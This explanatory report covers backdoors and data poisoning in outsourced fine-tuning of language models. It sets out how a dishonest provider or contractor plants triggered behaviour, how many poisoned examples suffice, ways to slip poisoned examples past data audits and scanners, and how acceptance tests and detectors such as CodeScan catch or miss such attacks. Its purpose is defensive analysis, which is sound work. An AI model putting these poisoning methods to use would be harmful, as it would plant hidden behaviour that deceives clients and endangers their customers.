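# Backdoors and Poisoning in Outsourced Fine-Tuning of Language Models

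## What a client hands over when fine-tuning is outsourced

In outsourced fine-tuning, a client pays a provider to adapt an existing language model to the client's task. The client supplies examples of the behaviour it wants and a few settings. The provider trains the model on its own machines, then either sends the client the finished model or serves it over the internet. Some clients outsource because they lack the hardware, others because the model they want is proprietary and its developer does not release the weights.

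The client does not see the training, so anyone who can tamper with the data or the process can change what the model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A model with a well-made backdoor answers ordinary questions about as well as an honestly trained one, so the tests clients normally run on a delivered model tend to miss the backdoor.

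### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its developer sets the weights by training the model on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning starts with this trained model, called the base model, and continues training it on a much smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. This training adjusts the weights Φ to make those responses more probable, by maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; Φ) over every response token in all the examples, where x is the prompt and yₜ is token number t of the response.

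The fine-tuning procedure has no step that separates good examples from bad ones, so it updates the weights by the same rule whether a prompt is paired with a helpful response or a harmful one.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, and each customised copy is as big as the original. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that needs fewer resources and is now very common. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, of size d × r, and A, of size r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 percent. On GPT-3,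 which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The trained B and A matrices make up a LoRA adapter. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, puts the usual size at a few hundred megabytes. The provider can deliver the adapter as a separate file, or add BA to W₀ and deliver a merged model that looks like any other full set of weights. An adapter can carry an attack despite its small size. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists adapters that attackers publish on sharing platforms as one of the main routes of attack.

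### One job from upload to delivery

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. It collects 10,500 old support conversations with good answers, keeps 500 for testing and puts the other 10,000 into a training file, one example per line. It uploads the file, picks a base model and chooses settings such as three epochs (passes over the data) and a batch size of 20. That makes 500 weight updates per epoch and 1,500 in all. The job finishes minutes or hours later.

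What the client gets back depends on the provider. OpenAI's documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning* shows the record of a completed job, which contains an identifier for calling the new model, references to result files, the number of tokens trained on, the settings and the random seed. The client can also try out checkpoints (copies of the model from the ends of the last three epochs), each with figures such as its loss and token accuracy on validation data.

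The provider writes every entry in this apparent audit trail. If it trained on 5,000 of the firm's examples but reported figures for 10,000, the firm would have nothing to check the record against. The firm's own evidence comes from the 500 conversations it did not share. It asks the model the questions from those conversations (a utility check) and releases the assistant to customers if the answers are good enough.

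Besides handing over a file, the firm relies on the provider for the identity of the base model, the data that went into training, and the settings and software used. If the provider also hosts the assistant, the firm relies on it for every answer a customer gets.

### Weights, an API, or several providers

How much of this the firm can check for itself depends above all on what it receives.

Some providers hand over the weights. Together AI, a cloud company, fine-tunes open models and lets the client download the result as a standalone checkpoint or run it on a dedicated endpoint at the company, according to its *Deploy a fine-tuned model*. The client can download the adapter or the merged model, as well as intermediate checkpoints. A client with the files can run the model offline, read its internal activations and compare its weights with those of the public base model. Inspecting the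 download is less useful if the provider then serves the assistant, because the copy that answers customers may be different.

Other providers give access only through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns a response. OpenAI's fine-tuning platform worked this way, but it is now closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Tessl (2026), a company blog and therefore a weak source, reported that managed fine-tuning was still sold for Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and for Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

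A client may also be able to give the same work to more than one provider. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents a detection method based on this possibility. The method assumes that some of the providers are honest and that the dishonest ones do not collude. All the providers must also be able to train the base model, so in practice it is likely to be an open model.

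| Arrangement | What the client can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Client receives the weights | Responses, internal activations, the weights and their difference from an open base model | The data and steps that produced the weights |
| Client gets only an API | Responses, sometimes token probabilities, and whatever figures the provider reports | The weights, the training, and which model is answering |
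| Client hires several providers | Everything in the weights row, plus differences between the providers' results | The training at each provider, and any collusion between them |

### What a dishonest provider can do

The worry about outsourced training goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a study of image classifiers. In its scenario, a user sends a model design and training data to an outside trainer and accepts the trained model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on held-out data. *BadNets* showed that a malicious trainer can meet that condition and still deliver a network that fails on inputs the trainer chooses, such as a stop sign with a particular sticker on it.

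A backdoor is only one way to cheat such a client. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, set out what a provider of language models could do, as a list of possibilities and not a record of cases:

- Under-training. The client pays for three epochs over 100,000 examples and gets one epoch over 50,000, which may be good enough to survive a rough check.
- Substituting the base model. The provider starts from a weaker model than the contract names, or switches to a cheaper one partway through.
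- Planting a backdoor or another hidden behaviour during training.
- Serving the wrong model. The provider answers requests with the untouched base model or a smaller copy and bills for the fine-tuned one.
- Fabricating responses. The provider returns stored or template answers without running the model, or alters what the model produced.

Most of these save computing costs, so any provider under pressure on price has a motive. A backdoor saves no money, so whoever plants one wants something else from the client or the client's customers. The attacker need not be the company itself. Jin and colleagues give the example of a malicious employee, and they also include the case of a provider that outsiders have broken into.

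### Tampering with the data, or with the training

An attacker who wants a backdoor in the support assistant may control the whole job or only part of the data. A data-level attacker can alter training data but not the training process. This attacker could be a contractor hired to write 300 of the 10,000 examples, or a customer who guesses that old support chats will become training material and writes one to plant the backdoor. Li and colleagues call data-level access the most common assumption in the current literature.

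A training-level attacker controls the data, the settings and the weights during training. A dishonest provider has this control by default. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues allowed the trainer to add training examples, change the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) or set the returned weights by hand. Jia and colleagues point out that papers on defences have seldom considered such an attacker, even though the idea dates back to *BadNets*.

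The neglect matters because one family of defences examines the training set. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, for example, run the training examples through the finished model and look at its internal activations, where poisoned examples often form a separate cluster. This can work if the contractor poisoned the data and the provider is honest, because the poisoned examples are in the firm's own file and the firm can search for them if it has the weights.

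A malicious provider could take the firm's 10,000 clean examples and train on those plus 200 poisoned examples of its own. The firm cannot find the 200 by inspecting its file, because they were never in it. Asking to see the real training set does not help either, since the provider can send the original file back. In Jin and colleagues' example, an employee adds the poisoned examples before training and deletes them afterwards. Training algorithms with a mathematical guarantee against poisoning also fail here because, as Jia and colleagues note, the guarantee holds only if the trainer actually runs the algorithm. They add that an attacker can in principle create a backdoor just by changing the order of the training examples, in which case even a truthful list of the data would not rule out a backdoor.

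The client can either inspect the returned model or ask for proof that the provider carried out the agreed training. Such verification requires repeated computation, secure hardware or cryptography.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means tampering with training data, and it can have quite different effects. Crude poisoning lowers the model's quality on ordinary inputs. After training on scrambled answers, the support assistant gets refund periods wrong and garbles instructions, and testing it on the 500 held-back questions will probably reveal the errors. Gu and colleagues discussed an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10 percent of the data caused errors on a chosen class 99 percent of the time. They expected the victim to notice, because a validation set would reveal the poor performance.

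Poisoning can also produce a slant, a general shift in what the model tends to say or refuse. Li and colleagues call one such shift "safety alignment drift", in which a model departs from its original safety policy without a trigger. It may start to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

A backdoor makes a model behave harmfully only under a certain condition, called the trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic, style or something else. The target output is what the attacker wants the model to produce when the trigger is present. For example, the support assistant might answer every billing question correctly except those that contain a certain odd product code (the trigger), and answer those with the attacker's bank details (the target output).

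Triggers need not be odd strings. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing attacks and describes some backdoors that need several separate words to occur together, which makes accidental discovery less likely, and others that respond to a topic or a writing style. It calls the latter "triggerless", but under the broader definition used here, the topic or style is the trigger.

A backdoor does not require a poisoned training run. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that edits a small share of the weights directly, using about 15 examples to guide the edit. The useful distinction for a client is therefore between harm that shows up on ordinary inputs and harm that stays hidden until the backdoor's condition is met, whether or not the attacker poisoned the data.

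Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the target output. If 190 of 200 prompts with the product code bring up the bank details, the rate is 95 percent. This figure means little without the rate on the same prompts with the trigger removed, especially when a clean model might produce the target output anyway, such as the label "positive" for a film review. Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the trigger, but the client can't because they don't know what it is.

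### How to score a detector

Researchers usually test a detection method on a mix of backdoored and clean models. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

Most detection methods give each model a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose a scanner gives four backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four backdoored models and one of the five clean ones, so its true positive rate is 75 percent and its false positive rate is 20 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four backdoored models but doubles the false positive rate to 40 percent.

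ROC-AUC summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 17 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.85. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

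Test sets often contain about as many backdoored models as clean ones, but real deliveries presumably do not, so clients should read these figures with caution. If 1% of delivered models had a backdoor, the scanner with the 0.5 threshold would, over 10,000 deliveries, flag 75 of the 100 backdoored models and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Fewer than 4% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

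## What an acceptance test catches: poisoning that lowers quality

A client's first defence is an acceptance test, which is a utility check with an agreed pass mark. Suppose the provider promises that the support assistant will answer 90 percent of customers' questions correctly. The firm refuses to pay if the model scores too far below 90 percent on the 500 held-back conversations.

### What 500 questions can measure

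The 500 questions are a sample of everything customers might ask, so a different 500 would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for this uncertainty. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score s on n independent questions has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 90 percent on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is 90 percent will therefore score between about 87.4 and 92.6 percent in 95 tests out of 100.

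A pass mark of exactly 90 percent would reject nearly half of the honest models that only just keep the promise. A fairer rule is to reject a model that gets fewer than 439 answers right (87.8 percent), which happens to an honest 90 percent model about one time in twenty. Under that rule, the chance of rejection depends on the model's true accuracy as follows:

| True accuracy | Chance that the test rejects the model |
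|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 89% | 18% |
| 87% | 67% |
| 85% | 96% |
| 80% | over 99.99% |

Poisoning that lowers accuracy to 80 percent has almost no chance of passing the test, but poisoning that lowers it by one point passes more than four times in five. In Miller's worked example, an evaluator needs about 969 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 8,700. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, warns that even on a few thousand questions a two-point gap is often within the noise.

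The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and support conversations often aren't. One customer may have asked about the same invoice six times, and a model that misunderstands the invoice will get all six wrong. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the firm's true standard error were twice what the formula gives, its test would reject an honest 90 percent model about one time in five.

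Adding more test prompts does little to catch a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one customer prompt in a million, the chance that at least one of the 500 test prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.05 percent. The firm would need about three million prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. Even if one of the 500 prompts did contain the trigger, the firm might not notice, because one bad answer lowers the score by only 0.2 points and would appear alongside about 50 ordinary mistakes. The real chance of including the trigger is probably lower, since the provider has the firm's 10,000 training conversations and can pick a trigger that appears in none of them.

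### Backdoors that spill into ordinary answers

Some backdoors can be detected without their trigger, because the training that planted them also changed the model's ordinary behaviour. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), which develops a protocol for re-checking training steps, measured this effect. The researchers gave each of four small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, a single weight update on one batch of examples. Between 10 and 75 percent of the batch carried the attack. In the "targeted refusal" attack, these examples taught the model to refuse harmless instructions that contained a trigger. The researchers tested each model on 200 other instructions, with and without the trigger, and repeated the experiment several times.

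The table gives the average percentage of instructions that each model refused, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Poisoned share of the batch | Llama-3.2-1B | Falcon3-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| 10% | 56.4 / 7.7 | 42.7 / 11.3 | 15.7 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 8.7 |
| 25% | 88.1 / 32.0 | 69.8 / 14.5 | 69.3 / 22.3 | 84.1 / 46.4 |
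| 50% | 81.5 / 59.3 | 72.9 / 10.9 | 81.9 / 61.7 | 88.6 / 65.5 |
| 75% | 88.6 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 15.4 | 85.4 / 79.8 | 87.1 / 82.2 |

At a 10 percent share, Llama refused 56.4 percent of the triggered instructions and 7.7 percent of the ordinary ones. At 75 percent, it refused 88.6 and 80.0 percent, so the trigger made little difference. Both Qwen models followed the same pattern. A likely reason is that a batch of mostly refusals trains the model to refuse in general, with too few normal examples left to teach it when not to.

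Falcon, by contrast, refused only 15.4 percent of ordinary instructions even at 75 percent poisoning, compared with 75.0 percent of triggered ones. A client therefore can't infer from modest damage to ordinary behaviour that the poisoning was light. Seddik and colleagues suggest that Falcon's architecture or earlier training made it more resistant.

The firm's test would still catch Falcon. A support assistant that refuses 15.4 percent of ordinary questions and gets 90 percent of the rest right scores about 76 percent. With Llama's refusal rate of 7.7 percent, it scores about 83 percent, and the test rejects it more than 99 times in 100. But these figures describe a model after one update. A careful attacker can use 1,500 updates, mix in plenty of normal examples, and check before delivery how often the model refuses ordinary questions. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard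 deviation of 30.7 points on Llama's 56.4 percent.

Seddik and colleagues also tried a jailbreaking attack, which trains the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For most of the models, the trigger made little difference at any share. At a 75 percent share, Llama complied with 58.9 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and 56.5 percent without it, up from around 5 percent before the attack. In effect, it had lost much of its safety training. The firm's 500 questions about invoices and refunds would not reveal this, because none of them is a harmful request.

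### Who gains from crude poisoning

Crude poisoning suits an attacker who wants the project to fail. A competitor who gets bad examples into the firm's training data could delay the firm's product, or leave the firm with an assistant that refuses to help paying customers. Li and colleagues list induced over-refusal among attackers' aims. In a customer-service system, over-refusal amounts to denial of service.

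A provider that gets paid on acceptance has little reason to poison a model in a way that lowers its quality, because it would lose its fee and probably the client. The forms of cheating that Jin and colleagues describe, such as training on half the data, are profitable only if the model is still good enough to pass. A provider whose shortcuts lower accuracy by one point still passes the firm's test 82 times in 100.

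Someone planting a backdoor needs a good score even more. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), a study of poisoned code models, points out that the attack can work only if the victim deploys the model. Jia and colleagues applied the same constraint in their experiments. When a backdoor lowered accuracy, they weakened it until the model scored about as well as a clean one, even if the attack then worked only slightly more often than chance. Otherwise, they wrote, the tampering would be "trivial for the client to detect".

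The exceptions are attackers inside the provider who don't care about its income, such as an angry employee or an intruder. They might well choose sabotage, and an acceptance test is a good defence against it.

### Poisoning without a trigger that keeps scores intact

Even when poisoning has no trigger and the bad behaviour is there for anyone to see, a utility check finds the poisoning only if that behaviour lowers the model's score.

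Insecure code is the clearest case. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps programmers build web pages with Flask, a Python framework. A clean model suggests Flask's own function for filling in a page template, which neutralises malicious text that visitors type in. The poisoned model suggests a different function that lacks this protection, so an attacker can run scripts in other visitors' browsers. The code runs and the page looks right. Any programmer who asks for help with such a page gets the flaw, so if the task counts as a trigger, it is neither secret nor rare.

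Coding benchmarks mostly check whether a program gives the right output, so code with a flaw like this can still get full marks. HumanEval, one of these benchmarks, has 164 short programming problems. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) reported that after three epochs its poisoned models solved 5.29 percent of the problems at the first attempt, against 4.5 percent for models fine-tuned on clean data. Given ten attempts, the clean models were slightly ahead. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* also found only marginal differences. *Poison with Style* (2026), in which the trigger is a coding style, measured a larger average drop of 5.4 percent across HumanEval and a second benchmark. That is still within the margin of error of a single HumanEval run, which is about six points either way for a score of 80 percent.

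Much of this evidence comes from attacks that use a trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about trigger-free poisoning. The same reasoning should still apply, because a test that doesn't measure security can't penalise insecure code, whether or not a trigger produced it.

A slant on one subject can pass the test in a similar way. Suppose the support assistant steers everyone who asks about payroll towards one outside company's product, and 10 of the 500 test questions concern payroll. If its answers are otherwise correct, the score doesn't change. Even if the firm marks all ten wrong, the expected score falls only from 90 to 88.2 percent, and the model still passes about two times in three. Reading the ten payroll answers together would quickly reveal the slant, but the firm would have to think to group its results by subject.

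### Scanning a code model for the attacker's output

Trigger search, which tries to recover a trigger from the model, can't help when no trigger exists. Yan and colleagues instead look for the attacker's target output, a method called target inversion. Their scanner, CodeScan, works because a model that has learnt to produce a particular piece of bad code tends to complete it when given the first token, even if nothing else in the prompt calls for it. CodeScan only needs to send prompts and read the completions, so it also works on a model behind an API that accepts partial code.

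The client first names the kinds of vulnerability it worries about. For each kind, it supplies 20 harmless pieces of code as prompts, each cut off just before the line where a secure or insecure choice would appear. CodeScan then takes each token in a vocabulary in turn, adds it to the end of all 20 prompts, and checks whether the 20 completions share a structure.

CodeScan parses each line into a syntax tree, replaces names and values with placeholders, and groups lines with the same structure, so it can match the same flaw even when file names and variables differ. Suppose the first lines of the 20 completions fall into groups of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next, so CodeScan keeps it and moves on to the second line. If the groups were instead 6, 5, 5 and 4, the largest would be less than twice the size of the next.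 CodeScan would then calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. Here H is 1.99, which is above the cut-off of 85 percent of the maximum (2 for four groups), so CodeScan would stop following these completions.

A shared structure is only grounds for suspicion, because harmless code is repetitive too. For example, models tend to list the months of the year after the word "month", whatever came before it. CodeScan therefore uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, to check each shared structure for the named vulnerability. If GPT-5 mini finds the vulnerability, CodeScan flags the model being tested and reports the vulnerable code.

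Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with about 7 billion parameters, covering three kinds of vulnerability and attacks with and without triggers. On the 7-billion-parameter models, the average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned models found with the share of alarms that were correct, was about 0.98. CodeScan wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models (7.4 percent). BAIT, an earlier target-inversion scanner designed for ordinary text, wrongly flagged 19, largely because it treats repetitive code as a sign of an attack. CodeScan took just under an hour per scan on average, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT.

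The scans raised two false alarms among 27 models, a sample so small that the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 24 percent. The researchers also stopped each scan after six hours, and a longer search of a clean model would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

They also tried to evade their own scanner, CodeScan. Lowering the share of poisoned training data didn't work on the model they tested, where CodeScan recovered the bad code even at shares too low for the attack to succeed reliably. Training one model to produce three differently structured versions of the same flaw worked better, because CodeScan missed one of them. However, that version appeared in the top five completions for only 2 of 20 triggered prompts.

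CodeScan's main limitation is that the client has to know what to look for. It can't find a vulnerability that nobody has listed, and it depends on a judge that can recognise the flaw. This is feasible for well-known security holes, but a slant towards one company's payroll product has no syntax tree and no agreed definition, so the method does not apply to it.

### Building a better acceptance test

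The firm was right to hold back 500 conversations, since a provider that has the test questions can train on them. The firm should also keep all conversations with any one customer together, either in the training file or in the test set, or the training file may reveal some of the test answers. If the firm tests the model through the provider's API, the provider sees the questions, so a later test needs new ones.

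Besides questions about the product, the test should include harmful requests that the assistant ought to refuse, and harmless ones that sound harmful, to check for over-refusal. A coding model needs security tests as well as functional ones, and the choice of checker affects what they catch. Yan and colleagues collected 300 pieces of vulnerable code, half disguised to evade conventional analysis tools and half to evade GPT-4. Without a hint about what to look for, GPT-4 detected 36 percent of the first half and 12 percent of the second, while the newer GPT-5 mini detected about 95 percent of each. The collection contained no secure code, so these figures don't measure how often either model raises a false alarm.

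Finally, the firm should put the same questions to the base model, if it has access. The fine-tuned model should do clearly better than the base model on the firm's own task, and about as well on general knowledge and safety. If it doesn't do clearly better on the task, the provider may have skimped on the training or be serving the unmodified base model.

Miller recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their total scores. Suppose the base model gets 90 percent of 500 general questions right and the fine-tuned model gets 87 percent. If the two scores are treated as independent, the three-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the models disagree on only 25 questions, and the base model is right on 20 of them. Comparing the models question by question then gives a standard error of 1.0 point, so the three-point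 drop is unlikely to be chance.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer it differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

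The firm should also decide beforehand how large a fall in quality it will tolerate, and compare the base model with itself to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does both.

A fall in safety scores is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation, but it doesn't prove tampering. Some backdoored models become easier to jailbreak in general, according to *ToxScreen* (2026). But Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety training, so an honest provider may deliver a model with the same fault. To tell the two apart, the firm could fine-tune the same base model on the same data itself, or pay a second provider to do it, and see whether the scores fall again.

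## Why backdoored models pass the same test

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the client to accept the model, so the attacker trains it both to answer ordinary prompts well and to produce the target output when the trigger is present. An acceptance test contains only ordinary prompts, so it measures only the first behavior, which the attacker and the client both want.

### A loss with two terms

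Fine-tuning makes the desired responses more probable by reducing a number called the loss. For a prompt x, a desired response y and weights Φ, the loss is −log P(y | x; Φ), which is near zero when the model gives the response a probability near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. When a training set mixes clean and poisoned examples, the total is

L(Φ) = Σ(clean) −log P(y | x; Φ) + λ · Σ(poisoned) −log P(y* | x*; Φ)

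The clean term adds up the loss over the ordinary examples, so it falls as the model gets better at the client's task. The backdoor term does the same for prompts x* that contain the trigger, each paired with the target output y*. The factor λ sets the weight of the backdoor term. For a contractor who can only add lines to the training file, λ is fixed at 1 because the training procedure treats every line alike. The contractor can give the backdoor more influence only by adding more poisoned examples. A dishonest provider can set λ to whatever value works best.

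The support assistant is trained on the firm's 10,000 clean conversations and 200 poisoned examples, with λ = 1. The losses here are invented, but they show which model the training favours. A good answer to a customer has an average loss of 50 in a well-trained model, and 300 in a model that replies to everything with the attacker's bank details. The bank details have a loss of 100 in an honest model, and 0.1 (a probability of about 90 percent) in a model that has learnt to give them.

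| Model | Clean term | Backdoor term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 500,000 | 20,000 | 520,000 |
| Model that always gives the bank details | 3,000,000 | 20 | 3,000,020 |
| Backdoored model | 500,000 | 20 | 500,020 |

Training moves the weights towards a lower total loss on clean and poisoned examples, and the backdoored model has the lowest total. Its loss on clean examples is as low as the honest model's because the backdoor task applies only to inputs that contain the trigger.

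The clean term also penalizes leaks. If the backdoored model gave out the bank details on just 1 percent of the clean prompts, its clean term would rise by 100 × 250 = 25,000, more than the 19,980 reduction from learning the backdoor. The firm's own good examples therefore help keep the backdoor hidden.

The firm's 500 test questions come from the same pool of conversations as its training file, so a model with a low clean term usually scores well on the test. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, goes beyond ordinary prompts, but Jin and colleagues point out that it covers only known threat patterns.

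### How few poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to describe how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters far more than their share.

Their largest experiments concern pretraining, the developer's original training of a base model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models more text, as developers do. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016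 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models.

An honest fine-tuning provider can still give the firm a backdoored model if the base model was poisoned, although fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the firm's situation. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that refuses most harmful requests, and trained it to comply when a trigger followed the request. Each training set contained harmless instructions, triggered harmful requests with compliant answers, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals. These refusals belong to the clean term and teach the model to keep refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent.

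Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the weak dependence on n is more trustworthy than the exact counts. A plausible reason for the weak dependence is that clean examples lack the trigger, so adding more does little to undo what the model has learnt about it.

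They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German reached 80 percent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The jailbreaking backdoor needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5-turbo than on Llama, and the number needed also changed with the learning rate, so no single number holds for every fine-tuning job. These experiments did not compare models of different sizes, so the finding about model size comes from the pretraining runs.

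Ninety poisoned examples would make up 0.9 percent of the firm's file of 10,000 conversations. A contractor hired to write 300 examples could include all 90 and still deliver 210 good ones. If the provider secretly added 200 examples, the number of updates per epoch would rise only from 500 to 510.

### What the poisoned models scored

Souly and colleagues also measured what a client would see in a Llama model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. They compared it with the original Llama and with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, using 100 questions from each of four tests. Two were the easy and challenging sets of ARC, which consists of school science questions. The third, PIQA, tests everyday physical reasoning. The fourth, XSTest, contains harmless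 questions that sound harmful, so a refusal there is a mistake.

| Test | Original Llama | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

A client who compared the poisoned model with the original would notice a sharp fall in quality, but honest fine-tuning caused a larger one. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the training data, which had only free-form answers and left the models struggling to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. They suspect that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied. It refused more of the 100 harmless questions, 39 against 29, but with so few questions that difference could well be chance.

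This comparison covers only one pair of models, and fine-tuning damaged both so much that a small drop in performance from poisoning could have gone unnoticed. The pretraining experiments give clearer evidence. In those, the researchers added a language-switching backdoor to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the poisoned version scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight benchmarks.

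### Poisoned examples with no harmful answers

The jailbreaking examples in these experiments contained harmful answers, which the firm might catch by filtering its training file. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether a backdoor needs such answers. Their attacker is a contractor or data supplier who can add examples but cannot control training.

Each of their poisoned examples paired a harmful request ending in a one-word trigger with the single-word response "Sure". They added an equal number of other harmful requests, without the trigger and answered with refusals, and filled the rest of the set with harmless instructions. They used 5 to 250 poisoned examples for the Llama models, and the whole set had 1,000 to 10,000 examples. After fine-tuning two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, they tested them on 100 new harmful requests that the original model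 had refused, with and without the trigger. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the responses were unsafe.

As the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, the Llama models came to answer nearly 100 percent of triggered requests with "Sure". With more than about 50 examples, they also gave harmful answers to 60 to 80 percent of triggered requests, though they had seen no harmful answers in training. Without the trigger, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers stayed below 15 percent. The threshold was about the same for both models and all training set sizes, so the number of poisoned examples needed is also nearly constant across fine-tuned models, at least between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

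GPT-3.5-turbo also learnt to reply "Sure" to almost every triggered request, but it wrote nothing after that word, so the attack success rate was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. They tested no other model families, so it is unknown how newer models would respond.

The backdoor term in this loss rewards only the word "Sure". The Llama models generalised to the harmful continuation without further prompting, so a search for harmful text in the training data can find nothing even though the backdoor works. Tan and colleagues also removed every harmful request from the training set, which weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. The smaller Llama gave unsafe responses to roughly 20 percent of harmful requests with the trigger and about 5 percent of those without it.

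A data audit should probably look for structure, such as many unrelated prompts with the same one-word answer. The firm could run that check on its own file in minutes. The check would find a contractor's examples, but not any the provider added later.

A safety test might detect the leak on requests without the trigger. The original model refused all 100 requests, so even ten unsafe responses would stand out, though honest fine-tuning can also make a model respond unsafely. An attacker can shrink the leak by adding more clean data. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, unsafe responses without the trigger fell from about 15 percent to nearly zero when the training set grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, as expected from the two-term loss.

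### When the model can run commands

A backdoored chatbot's text does damage only if somebody believes it. If the support assistant gives a customer the wrong bank details, the customer may still notice before paying. A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model that uses tools to edit files and run commands, often with nobody watching each step.

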